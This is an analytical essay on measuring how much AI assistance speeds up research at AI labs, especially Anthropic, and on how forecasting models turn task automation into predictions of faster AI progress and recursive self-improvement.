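The median respondent to METR's survey estimated a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025 and a 2-fold gain for March 2026, and predicted a 2.5-fold gain for March 2027. The upward trend is plausible, but there are good reasons to think the levels are too high. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's own employees, who know about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. METR weakly believes that this knowledge made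 them more accurate, though they may also do work that AI helps with less.

METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work by two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. A third seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the gain was in the quantity of output rather than its value.

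The sample may also be unusual, because only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part and many other respondents came through its staff's contacts. As a rough check, METR asked respondents how much pay they would give up to keep AI at work for a month, and the median answer was 29 per cent. This suggests they find AI useful, but METR considers the evidence weak, partly because most of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer.

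METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or in-house productivity researchers instead, since these people already have to decide whether AI tools are worth their cost. A manager can also see whether a team is finishing more projects, which is a closer measure of research progress than any one person's sense of speed.

### Polls of Anthropic's staff

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people across its research teams how much they produced with its Claude Mythos Preview model, compared with having no AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a median answer of about four times as much, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

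That last condition is sensible because it should exclude work like the small website, which nobody would have built by hand. But METR suspects people answering Anthropic's surveys include such tasks anyway. Anthropic itself expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower than fourfold. It says many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question's wording or their own biases.

The poll was at least bigger than the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which each had fewer than 20 respondents. For an earlier model, heavy users reported a median gain of 2-fold and a mean of more than 3-fold, according to a thread quoted by LessWrong user wunan. A mean so far above the median indicates that a few people gave very high answers. METR (2026) reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing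 the sample size, the granularity of the questions and how Anthropic framed them.

By October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded these informal polls on the messaging service Slack as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

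Part of the rise from 4 to 12 could also come from a difference in who was surveyed. The October figure covers people who used one model, and the heaviest users of AI may be the first to adopt that model. If three people in a team of ten report 12-fold gains and the rest report 4-fold gains, the team's average is 6.4, but polling only those three would give 12.

A median for "research teams" also combines scientists with engineers. Suppose two-thirds of the respondents are engineers whom AI makes six times as productive, and one-third are scientists whom it makes 1.5 times as productive. The median is then 6, and it would still be 6 if AI did nothing for the scientists. Anthropic could easily avoid this problem by publishing a separate median for each kind of work.

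### Lines of code and finished work

Company records don't require anyone to imagine working without AI. The best-known example is Anthropic's figure for the lines of code each engineer merges (adds to the company's shared codebase) per day, which rose eightfold. The measure covers people who contribute code. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it ignores quality. The company also says it does not reward people for writing more lines.

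Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026. That share alone doesn't show whether engineers write less code than before, because the answer also depends on total output. If output per person is eight times the old level, the remaining 20 per cent is up to 1.6 times everything an engineer used to produce. The remainder doesn't show how much people still write by hand either, because it includes automatically generated code and some of Claude's code that Anthropic's tracking missed.

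The eightfold rise is hard to reconcile with a simple account of research. By Amdahl's law, a researcher who spends half the week coding could finish at most twice as many projects if coding became instant. If each project needed as much code as before, the amount of code would at most double. A commenter on Kwa's post makes this argument and notes that it assumes nobody writes wasted code.

An eightfold rise therefore means that each project now uses at least four times as much code, or that the account is wrong in some other way. The extra code might partly replace other work, for example if a researcher tests five versions of an idea instead of spending a day deciding which is best. Kwa finds that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive in all his models, provided that new code is as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagree.

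Some of the new code is for work that people would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors in Anthropic's API a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. That is a large gain in speed, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to the job for that long. The fixes probably did more for customers than for research.

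Measuring output at an early stage of a project generally overstates how much AI speeds up the whole project. Suppose the sparse attention project takes 100 hours, with 40 spent writing code, 10 reviewing it, 30 running experiments and 20 interpreting them. If AI makes writing the code eight times as fast, the project takes 65 hours, which is about 1.5 times as fast. If the AI's code is also so long that reviewing it takes 20 hours instead of 10, the project takes 75 hours, which is about 1.3 times as fast.

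Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found this kind of gap in software development. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but raised releases, the finished versions that developers publish, by only 30 per cent. If both figures apply to the same developers, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

Pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can check before merging, come between the two. He and colleagues (2026) found 2.09 times as many pull requests per developer. Counting pull requests is better than counting lines, since a change counts once however many lines it has, but developers can inflate the count by splitting a big change into several small ones. A pull request that fixes a button also counts as much as one that adds a new training method.

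Anthropic says that human code review, a later stage of the work, has already become a bottleneck, and that its staff now have far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. It has added an automated Claude reviewer that checks proposed code changes before anyone merges them. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's chatbot website. The automated reviewer makes review faster and safer, but it doesn't provide the computing power needed to try all the new ideas.

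Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for the share of technical advances that AI produces, a measure much closer to the end of the process. A lab could list the improvements it adopted in its latest model and record who or what proposed, built and tested each one. Each improvement would then count equally, whether it took 100 lines of code or 10,000. The lab would still have to decide how to divide the credit when a scientist suggests an idea and Claude does everything else.

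### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a measure of how much of its research work AI does. The index rates Anthropic's own tasks on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. It appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work (level 4, where a person mainly supervises), up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work is at level 3 or above, and none is at level 5.

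According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method.

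Relying on written records could also bias the index towards engineering. A coding task usually leaves a request, a series of changes and a discussion of the result, but a scientist who abandons a bad idea while walking home leaves no record to rate. The index may therefore overstate how much of the whole research process Claude leads.

The jump from under 1 to 26 per cent may have been more sudden than the change in Claude's abilities. If Claude was already close to level 4 on a quarter of the tasks in February, a modest improvement would have been enough for it to reach level 4 on all of them. Conversely, Claude could become far more useful within level 3 without changing the 26 per cent.

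The index covers AI R&D as a whole, so it does not show whose work Claude leads. In year 2 the example lab has 900 technical staff, 360 of them research engineers. If Claude led 65 per cent of the research engineers' work and none of anyone else's, its share would be 26 per cent on the technical count. The share would be the same if Claude led 26 per cent of every group's work, including the scientists', but the implications for future research would be very different. Anthropic could show how Claude's share is distributed by publishing the index separately for scientists, research engineers, infrastructure engineers, data staff and managers.

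Anthropic also disclosed that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August. That is nearly six agents for each of the roughly 5,300 employees implied by its prospectus. Adding agents to a headcount would make little sense because one may be running a major experiment while another is renaming a file. Neither the number of agents nor the share of tasks they lead measures how much their work improved the next model.

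### Tests of research ability

Anthropic has also tested Claude on research tasks, and the results depend heavily on how much a person decides in advance. In one test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

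This is the work of a research or infrastructure engineer, with the goal and the measure of success already fixed. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold gain as a gain in real training, because its size depends on how inefficient the starting code was. A lab's main training code has usually had teams of engineers working on it for years.

Claude did more of the scientist's job in a second test. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open question in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between how well the weak supervisor does by itself and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

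The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, so this is evidence of research ability, not just coding ability. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Having a score also lets agents try many ideas and keep whatever works. Most research questions have no such score, and a scientist often has to work out what would count as an answer.

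The third test concerns research taste. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time.

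These were moments when the person had made a poor choice, so the 64 per cent does not mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. At 127 other moments, when the person's next step had been good, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the best model would win roughly 42 per cent overall. That is still impressive, and Claude might be useful as a second opinion long before it could replace the researcher, provided somebody could recognise when its suggestion was better.

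In September 2026, OpenAI claimed, based on its own measurements, that it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. Since OpenAI's definition leaves the choice of tasks to people, the claim is mostly about carrying out research rather than directing it.

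*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result. It tested agents on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and researchers may prefer their own approach to a question. But these researchers knew what a good answer would look like, so they could judge the quality of the research, which a count of completed tasks doesn't measure. An agent that writes flawless code for an unconvincing experiment would score highly on most of the measures in this section.

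### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

The most direct way to see whether all this help speeds up AI progress is to measure how fast a company's models improve. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

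METR then spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's data. It published its findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The researchers interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing figures, staff surveys and code records. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, quotes these findings at length and compares them with earlier estimates from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models.

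| Estimate | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5-fold |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7-fold |
| METR, from Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9-fold (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other labs' models included | 1.4-fold |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2-fold (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

The index in the third row is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. METR's estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku card because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers, and Infobae reports that METR is concerned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either problem would make the acceleration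 look larger than it is.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though it considers that number very uncertain and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The same calculation gives factors of 1.2 and 2.1 at the ends of METR's range.

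Anthropic's August statement compared AI-assisted research with research done without AI, whereas METR's twofold figure compares it with research in the past. The two are therefore closer than they seem, since 1.7 is still less than 2. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR nevertheless thinks Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

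Faster hiring probably doesn't explain the acceleration either. Judging by the revenue figures discussed earlier, Anthropic's staff grew 2.5- to 3-fold in the year to September 2026, about as fast as before. The growing share of sales roles in its job adverts suggests that its technical staff grew more slowly. Steady staff growth could sustain the old rate of progress, but it wouldn't normally double it.

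METR could check this properly, because it saw Anthropic's headcounts and records that credit progress to particular members of staff. Those records would be extremely useful for measuring different workers' contributions, but Anthropic removed a detailed description of the data from the published version, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says that revealing what drives the speedup could help others to go faster. He has promised a report with the company's own analysis.

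Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. As METR understands it, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" in that direction, which METR takes as a hint that AI could make such contributions soon.

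## How forecasts turn automated tasks into faster AI progress

METR estimated Anthropic's speedup from the company's own records. Forecasters have no such records for future years like 2028 or 2032, so they start from the tasks they expect AI to take over. They estimate how much research labour this would add, and then how much that labour would speed up AI progress. The result depends heavily on which tasks they count as research.

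### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which came up earlier as a limit on automation, also gives the overall speedup when AI makes several tasks faster by different amounts. Suppose a task takes up a share s of a project's time and AI makes it k times as fast. It then takes s/k of the original time. Adding these figures for every task gives the new length of the project as a fraction of the old one, and the speedup is 1 divided by that fraction:

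Speedup = 1 / (s₁/k₁ + s₂/k₂ + … + sₙ/kₙ)

The table applies this to 100 hours of work at an invented lab. In one case AI makes coding 10 times as fast. In the other it also makes running experiments and preparing data 4 times as fast.

| | Hours before AI | Hours with faster coding | Hours with faster coding, running and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Running experiments | 20 | 20 | 5 |
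| Data | 15 | 15 | 3.75 |
| Choosing and interpreting experiments | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Managing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | 100 | 64 | 37.75 |
| **Speedup** | | 1.56-fold | 2.65-fold |

If "research" excluded coding, faster coding would produce no measured speedup, because the other 60 hours of work take as long as before. Measuring only coding would give a tenfold speedup at the same lab. In the last column, the work other than coding falls from 60 hours to about 34, so excluding coding gives a 1.8-fold speedup instead of 2.65-fold.

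Halving the 15 hours spent choosing and interpreting experiments would make the project 8 per cent faster before any automation, but 25 per cent faster after the changes in the last column.

Amdahl's law assumes that projects still need the same mix of work and that people can switch to whatever work remains. If the lab's engineers can only code and everyone else is already fully occupied, faster coding would not increase the number of projects the lab finishes in a year. But a lab that changes how it works could gain more than the law predicts.

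The next table shows how much these gains in labour would speed up AI progress, based on the earlier formula for research effort. The calculation assumes that labour's weight is one third, compute stays fixed and yearly improvements are proportional to effort.

| | Progress if the elasticity of substitution is 1 | Progress if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster coding | 1.16-fold | 1.14-fold |
| Faster coding, running and data | 1.38-fold | 1.26-fold |
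| Unlimited labour | no limit | 1.5-fold |

When the elasticity is 0.5, the formula has the same form as Amdahl's law. Compute behaves like a task that takes up two-thirds of the time and never gets faster, so progress can become at most 1.5 times as fast, even with unlimited labour. With either elasticity, making coding 10 times as fast speeds up progress by about 15 per cent.

### What the models count as labour

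The main forecasting models apply these steps to very different kinds of labour. An early one is in Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*. Davidson then wrote a paper with Daniel Eth in 2025 on whether automated research would lead to an intelligence explosion, and another with several economists in April 2026 on how AI research interacts with the rest of the economy. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents the AI Futures Model, by the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. Thomas Kwa simplified that model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The newest model is Tadepalli's, from October 2026, and Tadepalli's paper also compares its approach with Davidson's work.

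| Model | What counts as labour | Weights | Source of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Tasks in AI software and hardware research | Elasticity between tasks of 0.5 to 0.67 | Economy-wide estimates of how easily capital replaces labour |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | All research effort, once AI does all of it | Return to research of 1 to 4 | Past efficiency gains in several fields, divided by growth in research inputs |
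| AI Futures Model (2025) | Coding labour, with research taste as a separate input | Exponent of about 0.5 on coding labour, before compute limits it further, and 1 on taste | Some data, but many intuitive guesses |
| METR (February 2026) | Human work on tasks that AI cannot do | Labour gets 12 to 35 per cent of the combined exponent on labour and compute | Other models and "asking around" |
| Davidson and colleagues (April 2026) | Research labour in AI, as one sector of the economy | A separate elasticity for each link between sectors | Epoch AI's data on lab headcounts, for growth in labour |
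| Tadepalli (October 2026) | Research tasks, weighted by the hours they take a person | Elasticity between tasks of 0.61, with no experimental compute | Epoch AI's GATE model of automation, METR's task times and staff totals |

Davidson's 2023 report defines AI research labour most broadly, since it includes chip designers. It forecasts how much more effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) AI would need to go from doing 20 per cent of research tasks to doing all of them. With Davidson's own settings, the forecast date for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost everything people can) was 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, updating the forecast with newer data on compute and algorithms brings that date forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

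None of these models treats data contractors as a separate input. The AI Futures Model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, who helped build it, personally forecast later dates than the model produced, partly because data might slow AI progress.

#### How much labour automation adds

METR's model is the closest to Amdahl's law. When AI automates a share f of the work, people move to the remaining tasks, so the labour on each of those tasks rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Research output is:

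R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

L is human labour, C is compute, and α and ζ are their elasticities. Kwa assumes that AI had automated between 25 and 50 per cent of the work by January 2026. He also assumes that human labour doubles every year until 2029 and grows by 10 per cent a year after that, but he does not specify whose labour this is. The example lab's technical count grew 1.8-fold and its payroll count grew 2.5-fold, so a doubling lies between the two.

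These assumptions imply that automation alone has a small effect. At 99 per cent automation, labour on the remaining tasks is 100 times what it was, but Kwa's ranges put α between about 0.1 and 0.35, so research output rises only 1.6- to 5-fold. The model predicts a 300- to 3,000-fold rise in research output by 2035, mostly from more compute.

Kwa's date for 99 per cent automation, 2032, also depends little on how much weight the model gives labour relative to compute because, he explains, both grow quickly in the model. Existing trends account for much of the result. If algorithmic efficiency kept growing 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold, automation would go from 50 to 99 per cent in about five years, assuming the middle of his range for how readily better AI automates more work.

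The effect of automation also depends on how far a lab can make up for doing less of one task by doing more of another. METR's model does not allow this. The AI Futures Model allows a little between coding tasks, and Tadepalli allows more between research tasks. The table shows how much total labour on those tasks could grow under each assumption if AI did its share instantly and the number of people stayed the same.

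| Elasticity between tasks | AI does 50% of the work | AI does 90% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (METR) | 2-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.33 (AI Futures Model, coding only) | 2.8-fold | 32-fold |
| 0.61 (Tadepalli) | 5.9-fold | 370-fold |

Two forecasters could therefore agree that AI will do 90 per cent of research and still disagree 37-fold about how much labour this adds. The value of 0.61 comes from models of the wider economy, where the mix of tasks may be much easier or harder to change than at an AI lab.

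#### How headcounts enter the forecasts

Tadepalli asks when a software intelligence explosion would occur, meaning an acceleration in AI progress that sustains itself without more people or chips. In this model, AI has to take over new tasks quickly enough, or the work that only humans can do limits progress. The computing power needed for the tasks AI already does also has to fall quickly enough, because a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations, although Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability.

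The condition on costs is usually the harder one to meet. It requires a return to research above 1, with research effort measured by labour alone, so it depends directly on headcount. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 uses total staff at OpenAI and other labs, which grew about 2.4-fold a year. If research labour had grown more than 2.5-fold a year, the return would be below 1 and an explosion would be impossible in the model. If it had grown 1.8-fold, as the example lab's technical count did, the return would be about 1.6. The choice between a payroll count and a technical count could therefore decide the central forecast.

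The condition on new tasks seems easier to meet, but the evidence for it is weaker. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests that each doubling of AI's time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before. At the recent rate of one doubling every 131 days, the human share of the work would shrink by 92 per cent a year. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's index, in which Claude led 26 per cent of research in August 2026 but did none of it alone or nearly alone. METR's tests leave out much of what researchers do, probably including the work that will take longest to automate.

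Eth and Davidson avoid this problem by starting from the point where AI already does all the research, so the division of work between today's scientists and engineers no longer matters directly. But their estimate of the return still uses past growth in research inputs, which depends on who they count in each field.

Davidson and colleagues' 2026 model adds feedback from the rest of the economy. For example, better AI earns a company more money, which it spends on chips that help produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues use the same approach to work out when progress accelerates by itself. They put the strength of every link into a matrix, and growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole system amplifies itself, is above 1. A lab short of research labour could therefore still accelerate if it earned enough to buy more compute.

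### Research taste as a parameter

Most of these models put scientists and engineers into one total. The AI Futures Model instead calculates research effort as:

Research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput is the rate at which a lab can run experiments, and it depends on coding labour and compute. Research taste determines how much the lab gains from each experiment. The median researcher has a taste score of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7. The lab's score is the average over its researchers, and AI replaces any researcher whose score it exceeds. If everyone had a score of 1 and an AI with a score of 3.7 replaced them all, research effort would rise 3.7-fold without any extra experiments.

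Doubling the number of coders helps much less than doubling their speed. Many people working in parallel get in each other's way, so the model takes roughly the square root of coding labour. Twice as many coders therefore contribute as much as the original number working 1.4 times as fast, and a shortage of compute reduces the gain further.

There is little evidence for the taste scores. A survey with only 12 responses supports the assumed spacing between median, 90th-percentile and top researchers. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kwa questions whether a simple average of the scores is right, since the best researchers can set the direction for everyone else. If one scientist in a lab of 100 has a score of 3.7 and the rest have 1, the lab's average is less than 3 per cent higher than if everyone had 1. That increase seems far too small if the top scientist decides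 which experiments the other 99 run.

Once AI has taken over coding, how quickly its research taste improves strongly affects further progress. Better taste leads to better algorithms, which can improve AI's taste again. In 38 per cent of simulations with Lifland's settings, this loop alone is strong enough to make each doubling of AI's effect on research come faster than the last. In the median case, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the one before, so the loop slows down unless the lab adds compute or improves coding.

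The model's builders used how quickly AI had passed through the range of human ability on other measures to estimate how fast it would improve at choosing experiments. But AI might improve much more slowly at this than at tests with known answers. Kwa also suggests that coding and taste may be two ends of one range, from small tasks to large ones. If so, a model that separates them could overstate the gap between automating engineers and automating scientists.

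### Milestones named after jobs

Forecasters often name their milestones after jobs, but milestones with similar names can have very different requirements.

| Milestone | What it requires | Date and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Research intern (OpenAI) | AI does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction | September 2026, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | A "meaningful, fully automated AI researcher" | March 2028, a company target |
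| Automated Coder | AI alone is worth more to the leading company than its human software engineers alone | Mid-2028, Daniel Kokotajlo's median in spring 2026 |
| Superhuman coder | AI matches a project whose coders are all as good as its best, 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous | December 2031, with the AI Futures Model's median settings in late 2025 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers obsolete | 2031, Kokotajlo's median in December 2025 |
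| 99 per cent automation | AI can do 99 per cent of AI research and development | 2032, if compute and efficiency continue roughly on trend |

The Automated Coder is a weaker milestone than its name suggests. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Suppose AI alone could do 60 units of coding a week, the engineers alone could do 50, and both together could do 100. The company would keep the AI if it had to choose, so it would pass the milestone even if it laid no one off, but laying off the engineers would still cut its output by 40 per cent.

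The superhuman coder, the main milestone in AI 2027, does the same job but has to be vastly more productive. Neither coding milestone requires AI to choose good experiments, which is the main thing a superhuman AI researcher must be able to do.

OpenAI's research intern and automated researcher differ mainly in how much people direct them. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* attributes the target for the automated researcher to Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. That target falls a few months before Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder. OpenAI may be more optimistic than Kokotajlo, but both dates could also be right. A system that completes whole research projects by itself might count as an automated researcher even if the company still needed hundreds of engineers to keep its clusters and older code working.

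The forecast dates also have wide ranges. In December 2025, Lifland's median date for the Automated Coder was mid-2032, with a 10 per cent chance of it arriving by mid-2027 and a 10 per cent chance of it not arriving until after 2085. In the AI Futures Model, the date depends greatly on how the time horizon grows. METR reports that changing one parameter, which sets whether successive doublings get easier or harder, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The modellers also have to choose how long a time horizon counts as full automation of coding. Lifland estimated about 130 years, which Kwa thinks is far more than AI would need before coding stopped being the main obstacle.

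Many forecasts moved earlier during 2026. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 until the spring update moved it earlier, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly again in a later update. In October, the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #190* that timelines to recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own successors, were moving into 2027. The personal newsletter *2027* claimed in November that several leading forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, though a newsletter is weak evidence of what other people predict.

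People also use "automated AI research" to mean what AI could do, what it actually does, and what follows from it. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI could make improvements as good as human researchers do at the same cost, even if companies still employ the humans. Full automation goes further. Transformer reported in March 2026 that Ajeya Cotra of METR saw a 10 per cent chance of it by the end of the year. Even full automation would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last.

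### Would automating engineering alone matter much?

If AI takes over engineering long before research taste, forecasters need to know how much faster progress would be in the meantime. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that the gains could be large. It lists tasks that take up much of a researcher's time, such as turning instructions into code, running experiments, checking for bugs and alerting people when something goes wrong. These are relatively easy to train AI on, because success is clear and a lab can record its own staff doing them. Scientists would still choose the experiments, but they would get the results much sooner.

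A test of whether AI can complete a research project by itself would miss all of this. *Four views of AI automation* makes a related argument for studying whole labs instead of models or individual researchers. A lab knows which tasks hold up its work and can train AI to do them. Faster engineering might also improve researchers' taste, since someone who sees the results of ten experiments a week should learn more quickly than someone who sees two.

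A thought experiment also supports this side. Most people would expect a lab to fall far behind if it had the same chips as its rivals but its staff took ten times as long to do everything. If slowing staff down would hurt progress that much, speeding them up should help a lot, unless today's labs happen to be at exactly the point where extra labour stops helping. That would be quite a coincidence, since labs of very different sizes have all kept hiring.

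The argument is persuasive about whether labour matters, but not about how much a lab would gain from more of it. With labour's weight at one third, the effects of changing everyone's speed tenfold are:

| Elasticity of substitution between labour and compute | Staff 10 times slower | Staff 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Progress 2.2 times slower | Progress 2.2 times faster |
| 0.5 | Progress 4 times slower | Progress 1.4 times faster |

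When the elasticity is below 1, a company can lose much more from slow staff than it would gain from fast staff. Coding shows the same asymmetry under Amdahl's law. In the 100-hour project, coding 10 times slower makes the project take 4.6 times as long, while coding 10 times faster makes it only 1.56 times as fast. This asymmetry doesn't require a coincidence, because the gains from extra speed shrink gradually.

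Having fewer staff is also different from having slower staff. Under the AI Futures Model's square-root rule, a lab with a tenth of the coders is equivalent to a full-sized lab whose coders work at about a third of normal speed. Likewise, 100 times as many AI coders would be worth about as much as the original number working 10 times as fast.

People who expect little from automating engineering alone stress that experiments need compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* agrees that further improvements in coding matter less as experimental compute becomes the limit, but it is extremely uncertain where that limit lies. Its 90 per cent interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research runs from a factor of 2 to a factor of 201. At the low end, automated coding would be little more than a useful tool, while at the high end it would transform the field even before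 AI had any research taste.

AI could also speed up work on only some parts of an AI system. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, whose compute requirements add up. If each part uses half the compute and AI engineers improve only one of them, algorithmic efficiency can at most double, because the other part still needs as much compute as before. Engineers would then have to improve the other part, which might require a new idea about model design.

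Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the simple calculation leaves something out. If coding, running experiments and data work all became instant, the 100-hour project would take 25 hours. With labour's weight at one third, that fourfold gain in labour would make progress 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. But METR's judgements about Anthropic imply that AI was already speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in October 2026, when people were still doing much of the engineering. This could be because labour's weight is well above a third, because faster engineering has changed how researchers work, or because AI is already helping them choose experiments. The 1.7 could also be too high, since the lower end of METR's range implies only a 1.2-fold speedup, which faster engineering alone could easily explain.
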